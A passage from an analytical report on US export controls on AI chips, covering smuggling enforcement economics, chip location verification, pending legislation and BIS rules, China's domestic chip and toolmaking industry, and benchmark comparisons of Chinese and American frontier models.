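Actual seizure rates seem to be far below one third. Epoch AI's central guess that 25% of smuggling is discovered includes cases that investigators uncovered long after the smugglers were paid. The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 were together worth less than $30 million. If the whole gap in the customs records for 2024 and 2025 was smuggling, that route carried about $1.6 billion of servers a year, and the seizures would be less than 2% of the annual trade. This comparison mixes different years and leaves out any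 seizures not reported in the news, but the error would have to be very large to bring the figure near a third.

The break-even rates above also assume a constant resale price. But seizures make chips scarcer in China, which pushes up the price and makes each successful delivery more profitable. If officials seized half of all servers, smugglers could break even by charging twice the purchase price. At a seizure rate of 80%, they would have to charge five times the purchase price.

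Enforcement therefore works rather like a tax, and it would probably deter commercial AI developers long before it deterred a weapons laboratory. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes would fill seven servers, which would cost only about $10.5 million even at five times the normal price.

### How much enforcement is worth paying for?

Economists have a standard argument that a government shouldn't try to catch every offender. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), Gary Becker added up what crime costs society:

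*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

*O* is the number of offences and *D*(*O*) is the net harm they do. *C*(*p*, *O*) is the cost of police and courts, which rises with *p*, here the chance that an offender is convicted. The last term is the cost of punishment, where *f* is the severity of each sentence and *b* converts it into a cost to society. For a fine, *b* is close to zero because the money only changes hands, while prison is expensive for everyone. The best policy minimizes the total loss, *L*. More policing reduces the number of offences but costs more, so the government should add more until another dollar of enforcement saves only a dollar elsewhere, which normally happens while some offences remain.

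George Stigler argued more bluntly in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that complete enforcement is too expensive, so a society aims for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. He also saw a problem with making every penalty as harsh as possible. If smuggling ten chips brings the same sentence as smuggling ten thousand, the sentence gives a smuggler no reason to stop at ten.

Neither economist's argument implies that the present level of enforcement is right. The enforcement unit's entire $122 million budget would buy about 400 AI servers, while prosecutors say a single front company bought $2.5 billion of them. The budget request would add $179 million a year. If that increase stopped 2% of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025, it would cost about $32,000 per chip, slightly less than a chip's share of a $300,000 server. If it stopped 10%, the cost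 would fall to about $6,400 per chip. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much smuggling the extra staff would prevent, but because enforcement starts from such a low base, the first reductions in smuggling would probably cost little.

The hardest part of using Becker's formula is putting a value on the harm. People who expect AI to transform warfare within a few years will value the harm from each smuggled chip very highly, so for them the formula justifies far more spending on enforcement than it does for people who think most of the chips run shopping apps and chatbots. Enforcement also burdens honest buyers with paperwork and delays that are not counted in BIS's budget.

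### Checking where the chips are

Investigators have usually pieced together smuggling cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips left. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latest cases, in which the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server company, in October 2026. The owner was arrested on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Location verification could alert investigators much earlier.

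The cheapest version estimates a chip's distance from the time it takes to answer a message. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key for signing its replies. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km between the chip and the landmark. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it should be within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, so the method works best with landmarks close to the data centres.

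Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the higher annual figure is roughly the price of 40 servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. But a chip can reply only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method can't track a server while it sits in a warehouse or crosses a border.

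Avellar and Grunewald compared ten methods that they think the government or exporters could introduce within about a year. They based the ratings on judgement rather than trials:

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Follows a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low |
| On-site inspections | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with records | High |
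| Remote video inspections | Watches through cameras fixed in the data centre | Medium |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Medium |
| Random return requests | Asks the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High |
| Delay-based location checks | Times a chip's replies to landmark servers | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looks for hidden links between the buyer and restricted companies | Medium |
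| Audits of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter did its customer checks properly | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Compares the declared use with the buyer's actual business | Low |
| Computing-power audits | Examines how much capacity a cloud provider gives its customers | Medium |

Random return requests are the least familiar of the three highly rated methods. BIS would keep a register of chip serial numbers, pick some chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs), so removing a few more should cause little disruption.

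A small sample can expose a large diversion. If a share *q* of a company's chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Nvidia initially couldn't find about 50,000 (37%) of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. If those chips really were missing, a request for five randomly chosen chips would have had a 90% chance of including a missing one, and a request for ten would have had a 99% chance. Finding a small diversion takes a larger sample. If only 1% of the chips were missing, BIS would need to request about 300 for a 95% chance of including one.

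None of the ten methods is foolproof, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining them. Location checks could run all the time, and inspectors could visit when something looks wrong. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests that inspectors should also switch the machines on. For any of these checks to work, BIS needs to know which chips should be where, but its current record-keeping rules don't require most data centres to keep an inventory. Investigators, who are in short supply, would also have to follow up any problems the checks find. Avellar and Grunewald favour having exporters or independent auditors do most of the checking, but the United States has no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

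Better hardware could eventually make location checks more precise. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package, a design they have tested only in simulation. There, a specialised 5G service cut the variation in honest reply times from about 39 milliseconds to 2.6, which reduces the uncertainty about distance from roughly 3,900 km to 260 km. The chip would stop computing unless it kept passing the checks. But the design would require new chips and a private 5G cell at every site.

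### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's unanimous approval in March 2026. Its sponsors present it partly as a way to export more. The original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Huizenga's office, suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries.

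Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim is easy to believe because Nvidia has itself worked on location checks.

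The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose location checks, periodic inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Relying on company statements would add little, since front companies have allegedly forged such paperwork already. Rehman (2026), a lay reader of the bill, also points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give dishonest owners time to prepare.

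Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Commerce would have a year after the bill becomes law to require tracking, up from 180 days in the original. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the bill were signed on those terms in December 2026, basic tracking might begin in December 2027 and stronger protection only at the end of 2030.

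On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the bill includes tracking requirements for chips and that the House could vote within days. The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told the reporters that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips. BIS already licenses some remote access under its November rule, but an administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

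### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers the three main routes by which restricted computing power reaches Chinese companies: smuggling, rental and orders through foreign factories. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Sales to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them.

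This closes an obvious weakness in the route the Supermicro defendants allegedly used. An official can now ask, before the servers ship, why a little-known firm in Bangkok needs $2.5 billion of them and where it will find the electricity to run them. A good forgery might still get past a licensing officer who handles 140 applications a year, but an order of that size would be hard to explain.

The second part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $28 million at $300,000 each. Those 760 chips are less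 than 1% of the 100,000 that a state-of-the-art data centre might have held in late 2024. Fewer than 380 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would reach the threshold, since each counts as more than two H100s. The rule therefore leaves room for small customers but affects any Chinese developer that wants to rent enough chips in one place to train a leading model. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

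BIS anticipated some simple ways around the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are counted together if their operators have linked them to share work and data. The requirement also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Operators that already rent out more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or a paperwork requirement, depending on who runs the agency.

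The third part concerns foreign factories. The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security gave them several ways to show that an advanced chip was not restricted. One was a fast track through approved packaging firms, which enclose finished dies in protective cases. The new rule narrows these options for chip designers based in, or with a parent company in, countries that need a licence for AI chips. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that the aim is to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also described fears that Samsung's chip factories and Korean packaging firms could lose legitimate business.

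Under the rule, Commerce will also look for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status under American export law. This may give Malaysia or Thailand a better reason to police the trade. But if Washington carried out such a threat, it would lose some of the cooperation its investigators need.

### Which gaps remain?

Smugglers can move to countries where the new licence requirement doesn't apply. C4ADS traced some shipments through India, for instance, which isn't one of the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list as the trade moves, but always with a delay. Moving does take effort, since smugglers need new front companies, warehouses and contacts.

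A Chinese company can also still rent a few hundred H100s at one foreign data centre without triggering the new requirement, and a few hundred more at another if the two aren't linked. Separate rentals like these are more useful for running a trained model than for training a large one, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. A Chinese developer could therefore still serve many of its users with foreign computing power, even if it had to train its largest models elsewhere.

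The rule also requires "knowledge", so a chip seller breaks it only if the seller knows, or has good reason to know, that a data centre will serve large Chinese customers. Sellers must investigate who owns their customers, but ownership can be hard to trace. An exporter would have struggled to determine who really controlled Megaspeed, for example, and most exporters had much less information than Nvidia.

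No enforcement measure will remove the chips that smugglers have already delivered, and those chips will keep working for years. They will matter less as newer chips surpass them, but only if smugglers can't deliver the newer ones too. The smallest military purchases are probably the hardest to prevent, because seven servers fit in a single van and the buyers will pay almost any price.

### Why machines are easier to control

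Export controls are easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips, because the machines are far fewer and harder to move. Officials have only a handful of sellers to supervise and a limited number of factories to watch.

A chipmaking machine needs spare parts, adjustments and software from its manufacturer long after the sale, whereas an AI chip can run for years without any contact with Nvidia. This dependence gives the manufacturer leverage and a good chance of learning where its machines are. A government can therefore weaken a factory by ordering the manufacturer to stop servicing its machines.

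Companies still divert chipmaking machines. Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty over equipment that illegally reached its destination through another country. But in that case BIS could investigate one large American company that had records to examine and money to pay. In a typical chip case, it faces a chain of small firms in several countries.

The bigger gap in the controls on machines is the equipment that manufacturers can still legally sell to China. The defence bill includes the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict more of these sales. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the original bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). To close this gap,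 Washington would mainly have to persuade or compel a few allied governments, above all the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies would lose the sales.

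## How far has denial pushed China to make its own chips?

Chinese companies supplied roughly half of the AI chips sold in China in the first half of 2026. Before the controls, Nvidia alone had about 95% of the market, by Jensen Huang's estimate. The controls probably caused most of this shift. They explain much less of China's effort to build a chip industry, which the government was funding years before 2022. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory now limit how many AI chips Huawei and its rivals can make.

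### Why denial creates customers

A new chipmaker struggles to win customers from an established one because its first chips are worse and it improves them mainly by making many and learning from the faults.

The Chinese government tried for years to reduce the country's reliance on foreign chips through funding and pressure. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for a programme that began in 2014 and 2015. The target was for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the country's needs by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30%. Officials had also pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better.

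Export controls gave those companies a reason of their own to switch. A firm that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has to smuggle them, rent them or find a domestic supplier. Firms that can still buy foreign products may also switch, for fear of losing access later. In April 2018, the United States cut ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, off from American chips. The following year, the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that no significant American control applied to YMTC at that point.

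Beijing has since reinforced the push toward domestic chips. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing encouraged companies not to buy American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. So lifting the controls wouldn't simply return Chinese customers to Nvidia, because their government discourages such purchases and a later American administration could cut them off again.

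### What happened after an earlier control

The most careful evidence that export controls lead Chinese firms to innovate concerns an older and milder rule. In June 2007, BIS began requiring a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. The draft rule had listed 77 product categories, but after a review BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products to build a comparison group. They followed about 10,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013, using customs records, official company surveys and patent filings. Some of the firms had imported controlled products before 2007, and the others had imported only products that BIS dropped. The authors then calculated:

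Effect = (change among importers of controlled products) − (change among importers of dropped products)

The second change serves as an estimate of how the first group would have changed without the rule. The study also adjusted for permanent differences between firms and for anything that affected all firms in a county in the same year.

The rule had a large effect on trade. Relative to the comparison group, affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their imports of those products from the whole world fell by 55.4%. They evidently found other foreign suppliers for only part of what they lost. Meanwhile, they and their Chinese suppliers put more effort into innovation:

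| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in the controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' applications related to the controlled products | +361% |

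The last figure means that suppliers' applications more than quadrupled, but from a base of only about one a year for every 50 suppliers. The increase was roughly 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or about 95 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group.

The R&D result is less secure than the patent results. It is no longer statistically significant when the authors pair each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, whereas the patent results remain significant. Much of the 49.1% may also come from firms that had reported no R&D before, because the study's scale gives heavy weight to any increase from zero.

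The supplier result has a different weakness. The invoices showing who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the authors assumed the same firms had been suppliers before 2007. Some may instead have become suppliers because the controls created an opening for them. Such firms would probably be unusually inventive, which would exaggerate the effect.

The timing is also a problem, because in 2006 China adopted a long-term science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, which were among the products BIS controlled in 2007. If the plan favoured the controlled technologies over the dropped ones, the study's estimate of the American rule's effect would include some of the plan's. Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization, but those tests wouldn't fully rule this one out. The study is still good evidence that firms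 respond to controls by trying harder, even if the exact percentages are doubtful.

### From a patent to a working chip

A patent application describes an invention without showing that a factory can make it cheaply or that anyone will buy it. Liu and colleagues found that the number of patents later granted also increased, which suggests the firms were doing more than copying foreign designs. They leave open whether the patents led to lasting improvements in technology. During the same period, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, so any benefit from the extra inventions hadn't yet made up for the lost imports.

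The difference between knowing how to make a product and making millions that work is especially important for chips. Suppose a chip has to pass through 500 manufacturing steps and one failure ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of the chips will work, but at 99.5%, only 8% will. Real production is more complicated, but engineers do have to remove many small faults, and most of what they learn never appears in a patent.

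The 2007 study is therefore better evidence of China's effort than of its likely success under the present controls. Those controls cover some of the hardest products in the world to make and cut Chinese firms off from foreign parts and advice.

### How many AI chips do Chinese firms sell?

The market research firm IDC estimated shipments of AI chips for Chinese data centres between January and June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares of the main suppliers. The numbers marked "about" follow from a total market of some 2 million chips:

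| Supplier | Share | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The five named Chinese suppliers together had 47%, and some of the "others" are Chinese too. This fits with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), which put the domestic share above half in July. Huawei's Eric Xu has claimed that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian site ServerNews, but IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't support that.

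The 95% share that Nvidia had before the controls is Huang's own figure, reported by the Associated Press in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang had a reason to stress how much business Nvidia had lost because of the controls, but nobody seriously disputes that it dominated the market.

Nvidia's share fell both because Chinese firms sold more and because Nvidia sold less. Its shipments dropped 44% from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which made up for at most about half of Nvidia's drop. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as the year before, and other firms had sold as many as they actually did, its share would have been about 48% instead of 34%.

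These figures count chips, which differ greatly in computing power, so half of the chips could be much less than half of the computing power. IDC also didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included advanced models such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running them.

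### Why Huawei can't make more

Huawei has more customers than it can supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre, equal to more than a quarter of the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Huawei's production capacity is limited, and it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

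New designs are arriving quickly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, though the company admits that supply can't keep up with demand. Huawei also links many chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each. It has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). But this approach uses more of the chips that are in short supply.

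One bottleneck is SMIC, the only Chinese contract manufacturer that can make 7-nanometre-class chips. ("7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology that TSMC introduced in 2018.) Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill.

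SMIC's finances look excellent. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7% of its capacity and its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

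But these sales cover all kinds of chips, so they are a poor measure of SMIC's output of AI processors. The "AI-related" products that the company's co-chief executive listed when explaining the strong third quarter were supporting parts, such as specialty memory and controller chips. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly argues that China's factories have proved they can make money on older kinds of chip but have not closed the gap at the leading edge. Huawei's newest phone processor shows some progress there. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown that found SMIC had packed the circuits more densely, though the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign competitors.

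Memory is the other bottleneck. In October 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT could reach mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

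Few companies would normally start selling a product when most of the output is faulty, but CXMT can because its customers have little choice. Since the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese firms have sought foreign memory through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

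### Chinese chipmaking machines

SMIC and CXMT need more machines to expand production, and Chinese toolmakers have gained customers quickly. Allen put their share of the Chinese market in 2023 at 9.6%, or 15% by another estimate. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put it at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their share is now 40% for machines that etch the chip or deposit thin films on it.

Part of this rise may come from earlier stockpiling of foreign machines. Allen found that Chinese factories had bought machines before new controls could stop them, and that many still seemed to be uninstalled in 2024. Such stockpiling first lowers the domestic share, then raises it when foreign orders fall. But it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If Chinese toolmakers' sales had stayed flat, purchases of foreign machines would have had to fall by 38% in one year to lift the domestic share from 25% to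 35%.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write that the 35% share exceeds China's 30% target for 2025. If they mean the target in the 2015 plan that Allen describes, the comparison overstates China's progress. That target applied to equipment for fairly advanced 14- to 20-nanometre chips, whereas the 35% covers all equipment and, as they acknowledge, probably reflects mainly machines for older chips.

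Progress has been slowest in lithography. The same 2015 plan called for China to make its own immersion lithography machines, the older generation that SMIC uses, before 2025, and extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. In September 2024, the investment research firm Bernstein expected China to beat its goals for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment.

Engineers at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have since reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine, with help from former staff of the Dutch company ASML and parts from older ASML machines. If so, China has reached an important technical milestone. But a factory needs machines that print accurately around the clock, and to replace ASML, China would have to make many of them without relying on second-hand ASML parts.

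### What China was planning anyway

Before the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, China had its 2006 science plan and 2015 targets, and a state fund had invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen concludes that the drive for self-reliance came first and that no change in American policy would persuade China to abandon it. Allen also points to solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese firms became world leaders without any American export controls.

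Research spending also suggests that the controls of October 2022 did not set off a boom. The R&D budgets of China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 onwards, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. However, these firms may already have been spending as much as they could use, and the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish theirs.

Some of Allen's evidence is weaker. One of his examples of early state support is the $1.3 billion that the toolmaker Naura received in 2021. That was before the large controls of 2022 but after Washington had acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC, so it may have been a response to American pressure. Allen agrees that the ZTE case greatly alarmed Chinese leaders and made them want domestic equipment more.

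Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, writing for the same think tank, conclude that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance. They focus mostly on customers and Allen mostly on government plans, so both accounts can be largely right. Beijing had offered money and set targets for years, but Chinese chipmakers still bought nearly all their machines abroad through 2021. The controls gave them a reason to try domestic machines.

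The AI boom makes it harder to tell what effect the controls had. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after the first broad controls, and demand for AI chips soared worldwide. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips even though no export control stops them from buying Nvidia's. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had also begun designing AI chips before 2022, and they would surely have sold or used more of them even without the controls.

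Without American restrictions, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories, which are far ahead of SMIC's. SMIC might also have received the extreme ultraviolet machine it had ordered from ASML if the Dutch government had not cancelled the export licence in 2019 under American pressure. China would probably have had better AI chips of its own design, but would have relied more on foreign suppliers to make them.

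### Denying chips and denying machines

The controls on chips and the controls on machines affect Huawei in opposite ways. Restricting Nvidia's sales sends customers to Huawei, whereas restricting machines and memory reduces what Huawei can make for them. In simplified form, the number of AI chips that a Chinese company can sell is the smallest of three quantities:

Sales = min(chips customers want, processors the factory can make, processors the available memory can equip)

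Suppose customers want 1.5 million chips from a Chinese company, the factory can make 1.2 million processors, and there is enough memory for 1 million. The company sells 1 million. If Washington then blocks more Nvidia chips and demand rises to 2 million, the company still sells 1 million, at a higher price. If it instead gets enough memory for another 200,000, sales rise to 1.2 million.

Huawei's position in 2026 resembles this example, since the company has raised prices and still can't meet demand. In the short run, denying China more Nvidia chips probably adds little to Huawei's output, and allowing legal sales might reduce it only slightly. The effect could be larger over several years, because higher profits and guaranteed customers help Huawei, SMIC and CXMT pay for new factories.

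Denying China chipmaking machines also creates customers for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura. Replacing the machines takes longer, because a toolmaker has to develop a machine and prove it in a factory before that factory can produce more chips. Since 2022, the United States has made the toolmakers' task harder by restricting the American parts and expertise they used to buy.

Huawei would benefit most from strict controls on chips and loose controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which would give it both customers and the means to supply them. American policy was closer to this before December 2024, while Chinese firms could still legally buy high-bandwidth memory. Allen warns that half measures on equipment have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including a stronger Chinese incentive to replace foreign machines, but few of the benefits.

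### How much did the controls cause?

The controls probably caused most of the shift to Chinese AI chips. Some buyers in China have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, so they clearly didn't prefer Huawei's. Chinese suppliers went from about 5% of the market to about 50%, a gain of 45 percentage points. If they would have reached 10% without the controls, the controls account for 40 of those points, or almost 90% of the gain. If they would have reached 25%, which seems generous, the controls still account for more than half. Both estimates attribute to the controls the effect of Beijing discouraging the use of American chips, which was partly a response to the controls but might have come eventually without them.

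For chipmaking machines, the controls probably contributed a lot, but their effect is much harder to separate from other causes. The domestic share rose most after the controls, and fear of losing foreign suppliers is a convincing explanation. But Chinese machines were also improving after years of subsidy, and stockpiling distorts the figures.

In the most advanced chip production, the controls have so far held China back more than they have pushed it forward. They gave SMIC and CXMT eager customers and a strong reason to improve, but denied them the equipment that would have made improvement much easier. If Chinese toolmakers supply good enough replacements, that equipment constraint will disappear, while Huawei will probably keep many of the customers it gained from the controls.

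## Have imperfect controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI despite the leaks, but they have affected companies' ability to run models much more than their ability to build them. The best Chinese models are only about seven or eight months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power. However, Chinese companies struggle to serve everyone who wants to use their models.

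### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's total and a third of China's, which would put those totals at about 22 million and 2 million. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.3 million, or 6%. Smuggling therefore raised China's total by about half, but from a low base. Across the full range of Epoch's estimate, China's share would be between about 7% and 13%.

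Other counts give similar results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* estimates from what Chinese companies do with AI that they need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 40% more than the 2 million above, perhaps partly because an estimate based on demand can include servers rented abroad.

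Export controls aren't the only reason for the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese developers are also short of capital. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips, Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer of them than American companies.

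The controls reduced the computing power Chinese companies got for their money. Before Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion of these chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the same money would have bought about 480,000 H100s. The H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this comparison suggests, so the loss was greatest for training.

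### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

A US government measurement is close to that average. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found it more capable than any other Chinese model it had tested.

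CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, then finds when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

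DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
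| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

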